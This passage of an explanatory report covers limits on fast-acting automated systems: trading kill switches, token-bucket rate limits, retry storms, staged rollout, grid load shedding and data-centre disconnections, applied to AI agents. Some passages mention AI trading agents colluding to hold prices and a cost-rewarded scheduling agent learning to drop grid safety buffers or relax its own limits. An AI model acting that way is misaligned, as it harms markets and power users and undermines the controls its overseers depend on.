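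Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded alike to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch or circuit breaker for use if defective AI models set off a crash, though this was a research question and not yet a proposed rule. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

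Her wording doesn't specify whether such a switch would stop all traders or only the AI agents. Wang and Saxena's results support stopping only the agents, since the other traders in their market brought the price back. To stop only the agents across a whole market, however, exchanges or brokers would need a reliable way to tell which orders come from them.

Part of the research is under way in *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. This could test Kohli's main simplification, that rule-following agents can stand in for language models. It is less likely to settle how a freeze should work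 during a four-minute crash, because it studies how managers divide up their portfolios. The project was still in progress when BIS last updated its description in June.

Hall's tone had changed by November 2026, when he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Halts and caps address volatility and perhaps the threat to the supply of buyers and sellers. They would do little about collusion, because agents can keep prices in their own favour without causing sudden price movements.

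The Financial Policy Committee judged that month that the most important financial functions still made only limited use of AI agents, and that safeguards should grow as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reported an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. In response to another question, 46% said they had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so it does not show how many of these agents can place trades.

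## Limiting how fast and how widely an agent can act

Exchanges can halt a market because every order passes through them. Most AI agents do other work, such as paying invoices, changing computer settings or answering customers, and their actions don't pass through any comparable central point. The firm that runs such an agent, or the service that receives its requests, therefore has to limit the agent directly. The usual tool is a rate limit, which caps the number of actions an agent may take, or the value it may transfer, in a given time.

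### The token bucket

Engineers often write a rate limit as a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r new ones a second until it is full. Each action costs one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In any period of T seconds, the agent can spend at most the b tokens it had saved and the rT tokens that arrive:

actions in time T ≤ b + rT

The burst size, b, allows for a sudden batch of work. The refill rate, r, sets the pace the agent can sustain.

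Suppose an agent develops a fault and takes 100 wrong actions a second, and staff catch it after ten minutes. Without a limit, it takes 100 × 600 = 60,000 wrong actions. With r = 1 per second and b = 20, it takes at most 20 + 600 = 620. But the limit only slows the damage, so if staff needed a day to notice, the same bucket would let through 20 + 86,400 = 86,420 wrong actions, more than the unlimited agent took in ten minutes.

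The designer also has to choose what to count. A bucket that counts payments treats a $5 payment and a $5 million payment alike, so a payment agent needs another bucket that counts dollars. A thousand copies of the faulty agent, each with its own bucket, could take 620,000 wrong actions in those ten minutes, so a firm with many agents also needs a bucket that they all share. A shared bucket also makes it harder to evade a limit by spreading activity over many accounts.

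### Knight Capital and limits on trading firms

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because nothing capped what its software could buy and sell. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran that old function, which no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled and so kept sending more orders.

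Knight had 212 customer orders to fill. Its system made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and left the firm with several billion dollars of positions it didn't want. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused them to run the old function too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

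Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

Since July 2011, the SEC's Market Access Rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on each order before sending it. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule, the first penalty it imposed under it.

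The European Union also requires a kill switch, a control that stops one actor completely and does not depend on its cooperation. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every venue at once. They must also cap the value and number of their orders, and limit how many securities a new algorithm can trade and on how many venues. The caps matter more against a fast fault, because a kill switch cannot undo completed trades. At Knight's pace, each minute of delay would have allowed nearly 90,000 more trades.

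Even an imperfect cap helps. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. A trading program began to sell the rest in small pieces and had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

### How retries keep a service down

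Knight's server was faulty, but software can overwhelm a service even when every part works as designed. A program that gets no answer in time usually sends its request again. This helps if the first request was lost, but if the service is overloaded, the retries add to the load, so more requests time out and are retried. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such retry storms as a common example of metastable failure, in which the effect of a temporary fault persists after the fault has gone.

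Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced such failures on a server running a language model, the kind of service an AI agent calls at nearly every step. New requests arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity. The program sending them waited two minutes for each answer and retried up to three times. If every attempt times out, each request is sent four times and the load rises to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity, so the server can never catch up. A server that normally ran below a quarter of its capacity could handle four attempts per request, but its owner would be paying for a lot of idle equipment.

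To trigger the failure, they raised the arrival rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to normal for twelve minutes. Without retries, the server recovered in eight or nine minutes. With retries, none of the requests that arrived in those twelve minutes got an answer, because the server was busy throughout, mostly with requests whose senders had given up. After a milder surge of 1.5 times capacity, the server recovered even with retries.

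Telling the server to drop a request when its sender gives up did not solve the problem in Zhang and Wang's tests of three models. Only 13 to 38% of the later requests got an answer. In their detailed traces of one model, a retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its own deadline, so the server started on it, dropped it, and then received another retry.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half, and the outages most often lasted four to ten hours. They point out that operators accept the risk to save money. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of ready answers, handles nine in ten of them. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten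 times what it can handle.

### Queues, retry budgets and circuit breakers

The standard defences refuse some work early so that the rest gets done. A queue with a size limit turns new requests away once it is full, since a request that will miss its deadline only wastes effort. Load shedding deliberately drops requests during an overload, and engineers used it to end over 55% of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. A service can also reduce quality before it refuses any requests. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives the example of Google Search, which searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded.

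Refusing work also takes resources. Google's *Handling Overload* notes that rejecting a very simple request can take almost as much work as answering it. In such cases the sender has to send fewer requests. A retry budget limits what it sends by capping retries as a share of first attempts. With the 10% budget that Zhang and Wang tested, retries can raise a load of 0.6 times capacity only to about 0.66.

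Their budget restored service with all three models, but it did little for the requests that had arrived during the surge. On the model they studied most closely, about half of these requests got an answer, roughly as many as with no control. These requests did better when a program in front of the server attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request. Every request then got an answer, though many came late. A late answer is usually better than none for an agent that can't finish its task without a reply.

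A software circuit breaker sits on the sender's side. It stops sending requests to a failing service and later tests whether the service has recovered. It has three states:

| State | What happens to requests | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open it |
| Open | All fail at once, without reaching the service | After a set time, it becomes half-open |
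| Half-open | A few go through as a test | Success closes it, and a failure opens it again |

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the half-open state prevents a flood of waiting work from overloading the service again as it recovers.

### Staged rollout and the CrowdStrike update

A rate limit controls how fast an actor works, while staged rollout controls how many places a change can reach before anyone knows whether it is safe. Engineers send the change to a small group of machines, check them, and only then extend it to more machines.

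On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, and many stayed down until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the update required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory out of bounds. A bug in the company's checking tool had let the update through.

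CrowdStrike already let customers choose when to install new versions of its main software, but the faulty file was one of the small updates that describe new methods of attack. The company sent those to everyone at once because a delay leaves customers exposed. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited even ten minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Ten minutes would have been enough because the crashes were immediate, but a flaw that takes a week to appear would pass through any shorter stage. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too. A firm with a thousand AI agents can do the same with a new model or new instructions by changing ten agents first.

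### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a major outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the program that maintains address records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. One copy of the program was running late and replaced the database's current addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the database with no address.

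Engineers restored the records in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted almost twelve more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and now tried to renew all the connections at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the system put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. After trying other remedies, engineers restricted incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines to empty their queues. The renewals finished 74 minutes later.

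An automatic safeguard then spread the problem. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, regularly test equipment and remove whatever fails. New servers failed the tests because their network settings had not arrived yet, so the safeguard removed working equipment, sometimes leaving customers with too little capacity. Engineers had to switch off part of the safeguard. AWS responded by designing a "velocity control", which caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed tests. It also decided to limit incoming work to one internal system based on the length of the queue.

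### Proposed limits for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), applies these ideas to a future economy in which AI agents hire and pay one another, and proposes a tiered circuit breaker. At the lowest tier, the system automatically slows unusually fast agents, or one part of the market, by raising their transaction costs or limiting how often they can call other software. At the highest, it pauses all non-essential activity. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a scarce resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. After a halt, full operation resumes only once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

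The lowest tier depends on how agents react to prices. Suppose each action costs a tenth of a cent. An agent that weighs costs will drop pointless actions, but a faulty agent may ignore the fee and take 100 actions a second. With a $20 spending limit, it runs out of money and stops after 200 seconds. The fee stops such an agent only if its spending is limited. The top tier also requires deciding in advance which activity is essential, because nobody will have time to argue about it during a cascade.

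Reid and colleagues sort the controls by who can impose them. A firm can cap its own agents' actions, tool calls and total use of resources, as well as the number of sub-agents they may start. It also needs a kill switch that reaches those sub-agents, since they can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. A time limit on each sub-agent is a second way to stop it. The operator of a marketplace shared by several firms can require a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, and can slow or pause all agents when their combined use of a resource passes a threshold. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to do this, so each firm can only cap its own agents.

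European law also has the beginnings of a kill-switch duty for some AI outside trading. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to suspend a system when they have reason to think it may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues interpret this duty as absolute, unlike most of Article 26's other requirements. But the duty begins only when somebody notices a problem, and how much an agent can do before then depends on its rate limit.

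The evidence for these controls varies a great deal:

| Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limited queues, load shedding and software circuit breakers | Long use in ordinary software |
| Order limits and kill switches for trading algorithms | In use and required by law |
| Retry budgets and queue limits for language-model servers | Experiments by Zhang and Wang |
| Freezes and loss limits for AI trading agents | Simulation by Wang and Saxena |
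| Tiered breakers for agent economies | Proposed by Tomašev and colleagues |
| Transaction delays and shared limits across organisations | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |

### Setting a limit from normal traffic

Reid and colleagues call the choice of thresholds "non-trivial". A threshold must be high enough for the agent to handle normal traffic, but low enough to keep any harm within what the firm can tolerate.

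In an invented example, a shop's agent issues refunds of up to $200 each. Several weeks of records show 180 refunds in the busiest hour, an average of three a minute, and 12 in the busiest minute. The designer allows some room above these figures and sets r = 4 per minute and b = 15. If staff need ten minutes to catch a fault, the agent can issue 15 + 4 × 10 = 55 wrong refunds in that time, worth up to $11,000.

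Suppose the shop can afford to lose only $8,000, or 40 refunds. With the same burst size, r can be at most (40 − 15)/10 = 2.5 per minute, which is too slow for the busiest hour. If staff can catch a fault in five minutes instead of ten, the original limit allows only 35 wrong refunds, worth $7,000. The shop could also lower the maximum refund or have a person approve large ones.

Setting a circuit breaker requires a similar study of past traffic. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) describes software in which a breaker opens by default if 10% of at least 100 requests fail within 30 seconds, and stays open for five seconds. The guide suggests starting with a failure threshold of 50% or more, so that a minor disturbance doesn't cut off a working service. Engineers then divide their peak-time records into 30-second windows and find how many requests a window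 needs for its failure rate to be stable, since one or two failures among very few requests can look like an outage. If fewer than half the windows reach that number, the breaker would be inactive most of the time, so the windows should be longer.

Past traffic is a poor guide to rare events, when people may need the agent most. If the shop recalls a product and 600 customers ask for refunds within an hour, the limit allows 15 + 4 × 60 = 255 refunds, and the other 345 customers wait. Some will ask again, which adds to the queue. The shop therefore needs a named person who can raise the limit for a fixed time.

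AWS's customers experienced this kind of drawback during the recovery in 2025. The restrictions that helped to end the collapse also rejected many of their requests to start new servers, with the message "request limit exceeded". Engineers lifted the last restrictions more than eight hours after the connections were back.

Zhang and Wang measured the downside of a tight limit. When they capped the server's queue at 100 requests, service recovered as early as their test could register, but only 41% of the requests from the surge got an answer, compared with 52% with no control. With a cap of 338, the number the server could clear within the two-minute deadline, service recovered in only half of the runs. Changing the order of work helped the surge requests far more. About 93% of them got an answer when there was a cap of 100 in front of the server, dropped requests were cancelled, and the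 newest requests were served first once the queue grew long.

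## Reserves, load shedding and separation in power grids

A power grid has to match supply to demand from one second to the next, whereas a computer service can make requests wait in a queue. If a power station fails, it affects every other generator on the grid almost at once. Grids therefore have several buffers that act in sequence. Inertia slows the disturbance, and reserves replace the missing power. If the reserves fall short, load shedding disconnects some customers. If the grid as a whole cannot keep running, islanding, which splits it into parts that can each run alone, may still keep the power on in some areas.

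### Inertia

The generators in conventional power stations are heavy rotating machines, and all those on one grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. Their rotational energy acts as an automatic buffer. When demand exceeds supply, some of that energy covers the gap, and the machines slow down.

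Engineers measure it with the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the machines could deliver their full rated output from rotation alone. If their combined rating is S, they store H × S of energy. That energy depends on the square of the frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. From this it follows that after a sudden loss of supply, frequency starts to fall at a rate of

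df/dt = (P lost × f0) / (2 × H × S)

where f0 is the normal frequency. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has generators rated at 25 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, roughly equivalent to gigawatts here) and H is 4 seconds. If it loses 1 GW, the rate is (1 × 50)/(2 × 4 × 25) = 0.25 Hz per second. With no response, frequency would drop by 1 Hz in about four seconds. Halving H halves that time to two seconds. A few hertz below normal, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage.

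Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add little inertia unless their software imitates it. A grid that relies on them has less time to respond, although a battery can respond much faster than a conventional power station.

### Reserves and the loss of one element

Reserves are classed by speed. In continental Europe, the fastest class must start within two seconds and reach full output within 30, according to FAU (2025), a note from a German university. Australia buys reserves that act within six seconds, 60 seconds and five minutes (AEMO, *Load Shedding in South Australia on Sunday 1 November 2015*, 2016). The slower classes take over from the faster ones, which can then be restored for the next failure.

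How quickly reserves must act depends on the grid's inertia. In the example grid, a reserve that starts after two seconds and rises steadily to 1 GW at 30 seconds would let frequency fall by about 4 Hz, which few power stations would tolerate. The European timetable works because the continental grid is many times larger, so the same loss changes its frequency far less. If batteries in the example grid rose steadily to 1 GW within one second, frequency would fall by only about 0.125 Hz.

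Under the usual rule for grid reliability, called N-1, a grid with N elements must keep running after the loss of any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a power station. The rule does not cover a second loss that occurs before operators have adjusted to the first.

Planners also use the reserve margin to look years ahead. It is the generating capacity beyond expected peak demand, expressed as a percentage of that demand. A grid with 60 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 50 GW has a margin of 20%. The margin doesn't show how fast the spare plants can start, or whether one cold night could stop many of them at once. Spare plants also earn little in normal times, so their owners have a reason to close them.

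### Setting the stages of load shedding

Under-frequency load shedding automatically disconnects customers in blocks as frequency falls. The first threshold should be low enough to let reserves handle ordinary failures, and the last should be high enough to be reached well before power stations start to disconnect. Britain has nine stages, and the first aims to cut 5% of demand, according to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*. Spain starts at 49.5 Hz with the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, which can stop without cutting off anyone's electricity, and starts disconnecting customers at 49 Hz.

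Suppose the example grid loses 3 GW and has no reserves. Frequency starts falling at 0.75 Hz per second. The grid has four 1 GW blocks, with thresholds at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6 and 48.4 Hz, and each switch takes 0.2 seconds to open. Each block that disconnects slows the fall. After about two and a half seconds, three blocks are off and frequency stops falling at 48.55 Hz, just above the fourth threshold.

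If H is only 1 second, frequency falls at 3 Hz per second. It drops from the first threshold to the fourth in the time one switch takes to open, so all four blocks disconnect. The grid then cuts 4 GW of demand to cover a loss of 3 GW, and frequency starts to rise. With still less inertia, frequency could reach the limits of the power stations before the first switch opened.

### Great Britain, August 2019

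Lightning struck a transmission line in England at 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019. National Grid ESO (2020), the system operator, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, the amount the security standards required to cover the loss of the largest generator.

About 150 MW of small local generators disconnected, as engineers expect after a lightning strike. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm also cut its output by 737 MW, and a turbine at the Little Barford gas plant stopped, removing another 244 MW. Frequency then fell so quickly that protection equipment disconnected another 350 MW of small generators, according to National Grid ESO's technical report. The remaining turbines at Little Barford stopped too, bringing the total loss to nearly 1,900 MW.

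When the frequency of Britain's grid fell to 48.8 Hz on 9 August 2019, the first stage of load shedding cut off more than a million customers, and the grid recovered within 45 minutes. The energy regulator's inquiry, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), concluded that the shedding had contained the event. According to Ofgem findings quoted in Net Zero Watch's *The role of distributed generation in the UK blackout of 9 August*, the local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but the national grid got only 350 MW of relief. About 550 MW of small-scale generation was lost at the same time, at least some of it probably because it was on the same circuits as the disconnected customers.

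The N-1 calculation had a similar weakness. Utility Week reported Ofgem's finding that a fault on another line could by itself have removed up to 1,600 MW that day, because small generators would have disconnected along with the large ones. Thousands of small generators with the same protection setting can fail together like a single large power station, so the reserve has to be big enough to cover their combined output.

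The harm also spread beyond the grid to the railways. Although power soon returned, some trains' own safety systems shut them down and left them stranded, and operators cancelled or delayed more than 500 services.

### South Australia, September 2016

South Australia lost its entire supply in 87 seconds. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the market operator's inquiry, found that two tornadoes had damaged three transmission lines, causing six brief voltage dips in about two minutes. Most of the wind farms could withstand each dip, but eight of them had a setting, unknown to AEMO at the time, that cut their output after a certain number of dips within two minutes. Together with a ninth, they reduced supply by 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

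The main link to the neighbouring state of Victoria, the Heywood interconnector, automatically carried more power to make up the difference. It overloaded, and a protection scheme disconnected it. This left South Australia as an electrical island with demand of about 1,800 MW and a supply shortage of about 1,000 MW. Frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work, and 850,000 customers lost power.

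Islanding requires each part to have enough generation, inertia and control to run alone. The Heywood link had failed before without blacking out the whole state. *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017), a news article, quotes the operator's explanation that inertia was significantly lower this time because fewer conventional generators were running. According to AEMO and ElectraNet's *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016), published seven months before the blackout, the state could run securely with so much wind and solar power if either the link was working or enough conventional generation was running. On the day, the tornadoes and the wind farms' setting led to the loss of the link when too little conventional generation was running.

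The wind farms changed their settings soon afterwards. AEMO set a minimum number of conventional generators and restricted the flow on the link, so that losing the link alone would not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. Even at that rate, frequency drops 1 Hz in a third of a second. AEMO therefore proposed studying a scheme that would shed load as soon as the link began to overload, early enough to prevent separation.

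### North America in 2003 and Texas in 2021

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. The US-Canada task force traced its start to northern Ohio, where the utility's alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. Overgrown trees then disabled three major lines within 36 minutes. After the first line failed, the operators should have adjusted the grid so that it could survive losing another, but they didn't know the line was out.

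The trouble stayed local for about an hour. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped it from spreading. The area had no automatic shedding that responded to low voltage, and nobody ordered a manual cut. Shortly after 4 p.m. a fourth line disconnected because its protection responded to heavy flow and low voltage as it would to a short circuit. Similar disconnections spread the collapse across the region within minutes.

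Islanding had mixed results. Most of New England separated and kept its power, and an island around the hydroelectric plants of western New York and part of Ontario survived and later helped restart the rest. Other islands had too little generation and collapsed despite automatic load shedding.

Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021 because a winter storm froze power stations, gas wells and pipelines. The inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable over two days. That was nearly half of the state's record winter demand. The plants that made up the reserve margin were exposed to the same cold as the others, and Texas had only weak links to neighbouring grids.

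Early on 15 February, frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, generators could have begun to disconnect. Operators saved the grid by ordering utilities to cut off customers, shedding up to 20,000 MW of demand at the worst point. But cuts meant to last hours went on for days in freezing weather, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Some of the cuts also reduced the supply of electricity, because they stopped equipment that produced or moved gas for the power stations. The owners of that equipment had not registered it as critical.

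### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Automatic load shedding worked as intended but did not save the grids, because it was designed for a shortage of power and the original problem was high voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules required conventional power stations to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less, they did less to hold the voltage down.

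In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid. The grid operator calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. It then asked for another power station to help control the voltage, but that station needed an hour and a half to start (Government of Spain, 2025). A different station that should have been available had dropped out the evening before, and the grid operator had decided not to replace it for the middle of the day.

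ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnects |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW in five provinces begins to disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
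| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France and Morocco are all open |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. The loop gain had passed 1, so each round of disconnections set off a larger one. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, which added to each round.

Load shedding began once the loss of power plants had lowered the frequency to 49.5 Hz. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, records that the first step disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps and the second another 588 MW. Industrial and household customers followed at 49 Hz. Each cut narrowed the gap between supply and demand but also raised the already excessive voltage, because lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power.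 A direct-current cable kept sending 1,000 MW to France almost until the grid collapsed, because operators had fixed its output to help calm the earlier swings.

More inertia would not have helped much in the Iberian blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that, by Red Eléctrica's figures, inertia was above the recommended European level that day, and that in the expert panel's simulations even more would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Inertia is a more important buffer in some blackouts than in others, and in South Australia load shedding failed because the grid had too little of it.

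Separation did work at the border, where disconnecting the lines to France kept the collapse out of nearly all the rest of Europe. Those grids could then help restart the one that had failed. But Red Eléctrica could not have disconnected only the failing part of Spain. Spain's grid is a dense mesh with no natural place to divide it, and nobody could have known in advance whether supply would match demand in the remaining parts.

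Red Eléctrica mainly blamed the power stations. It said conventional plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as required and others had disconnected too early. It counted twelve separate contingencies, far more than the one that N-1 requires a grid to survive. The government thought Red Eléctrica might also have scheduled too few plants to control the voltage. The expert panel, which didn't assign liability, found weaknesses on both sides. Several large generators delivered the reactive power expected of them less than 75% of the time. The grid's shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, needed a person to switch them on, and only 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Most of the later failures were consequences of the earlier ones, so the count of twelve makes the event seem unluckier than it was.

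The panel recommended automatic switching for the reactors, checks on the protection settings of power stations, and emergency plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. It also wanted load shedding to skip circuits that are sending solar power into the grid, which would address the problem Britain had in 2019.

### Many controllers on one grid

Grid companies already use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. AI agents could also trade electricity, run batteries or decide when cars charge. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes imagined scenarios for a future grid full of such agents. In these scenarios, trading agents herd and make prices volatile, agents keep prices high without any agreement, and different kinds of agents make markets chaotic by reacting to each other. The paper didn't test these scenarios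 in experiments, so they don't indicate how likely any of this is.

Ordinary software has already caused a mild version of the problem. Spanish solar plants can change their output within seconds when the market price changes. Red Eléctrica noted that this helps each plant's finances but not necessarily the grid's stability. ENTSO-E found that some of these changes were as abrupt as switching equipment on or off. About 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced output in the minute before the first major disconnection in 2025, and the voltage rose as they did.

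If AI agents in a million homes each start charging a battery at 5 kW because the price has dropped, demand jumps by 5 GW. In the example grid, frequency would start to fall at 1.25 Hz per second. An attacker who controlled the batteries could cause the same jump. Limiting how fast each device may change its power, and giving each device a different delay, would spread the jump over minutes. Similar measures worked in Kohli's simulation of savings managed by AI, and the expert panel also recommended smoothing rapid changes in output.

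An agent that schedules power stations would also decide how much of each buffer the grid has that day. Running an extra plant only for its inertia or voltage control looks wasteful on nearly every day of the year, so an agent rewarded for low costs could learn to leave such plants off. Limits like AEMO's minimum number of conventional generators can prevent this if they are set outside the agent, where it can't relax them to save money.

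### Data centres that disconnect together

The data centres that run AI models are a more immediate problem for grids. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid after a fault on one transmission line. NERC's *Incident Review* found that their own protection had moved them to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

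The line's automatic controls had tried several times to restore it, which is normally a useful buffer because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. But many data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. Around 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. South Australia's wind farms had failed in the same way in 2016, when a setting that counted dips caused a lasting loss of generation after a series of short disturbances.

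Losing demand raises frequency and voltage, whereas losing a power station lowers frequency. NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for sudden losses of demand on this scale. In 2024 the effect was small. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supported it.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, a line failed just before 8 a.m. and nearly 3,000 MW of data centres disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 MW more to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. PJM reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

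The second wave was a little over a third the size of the first, which suggests a loop gain of somewhat less than 0.4. The disturbance therefore died out, whereas in Spain it grew. In both cases, equipment disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, which raised the voltage for everything still connected. The gain could be higher where data centres make up more of the demand, or when the grid has less equipment to hold the voltage down.

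A PJM official said the data centres were too sensitive to changes in voltage. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, blamed poor coordination. He argued that data-centre designers copied the same protection settings from site to site without matching them to the way utilities restore lines. The 2024 event supports his explanation, because most of the loss came from the rule that counted dips. The 2026 event fits PJM's explanation better, because most of the load disconnected as soon as the line failed. Under either explanation, the danger came from thousands of devices sharing a setting that would have been harmless in one building.

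### Rules for data centres and curtailment on request

NERC's mandatory standards do not yet apply to data centres. NERC formed a task force in August 2024, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) states that NERC must act now. It began by giving advice and asking questions. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* describes a 2025 recommendation that required grid companies to report back by January 2026. In May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, asking planners to collect the settings of data centres' backup systems and how fast each site would reconnect.

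In Texas, binding rules that took effect on 1 August 2026 require large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, which is known as ride-through. On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to submit the first binding national standards by 31 December. PJM expects these to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which would follow in 2027. The July 2026 event could therefore happen again before any national rule requires ride-through. NERC's draft would cover sites with connections of at least 20 MW, a threshold far below the size of the largest AI data centres.

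The equipment that causes these events could also make data centres a useful buffer. A site that can switch to batteries in a fraction of a second could do so at the grid operator's request, offsetting the loss of a failed power station faster than most reserves can. Texas Senate Bill 6, a law from June 2025, requires new sites of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. FERC has told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, including the terms they offer to customers willing to cut their demand, who may get connected sooner.

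With curtailment on request, unlike in the Virginia events, the operator chooses how much demand to cut and when. The operator needs the same control over how that demand returns. If 1,500 MW of data centres reconnect at once, the jump in demand is as large as the loss of a big power station, so NERC wants agreements that limit how fast they reconnect. Operators also need the ride-through rules before they can rely on curtailment. A fault that knocks out a power station may lower the voltage enough that nearby data centres switch to backup power on their own, leaving no demand at those sites for the operator to cut.

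## Making an agent's actions reversible

A grid operator can reconnect the customers it cut off, but it cannot undo the outage. Payments are easier to reverse. Many payment systems have a reversal window, the time during which someone can cancel or undo a completed action. It lasts months for a card payment and may not exist for an instant transfer. The window's length matters more when AI agents make the payments, because an agent can spend money in seconds and its owner may not look at the purchase for weeks.

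### A card payment

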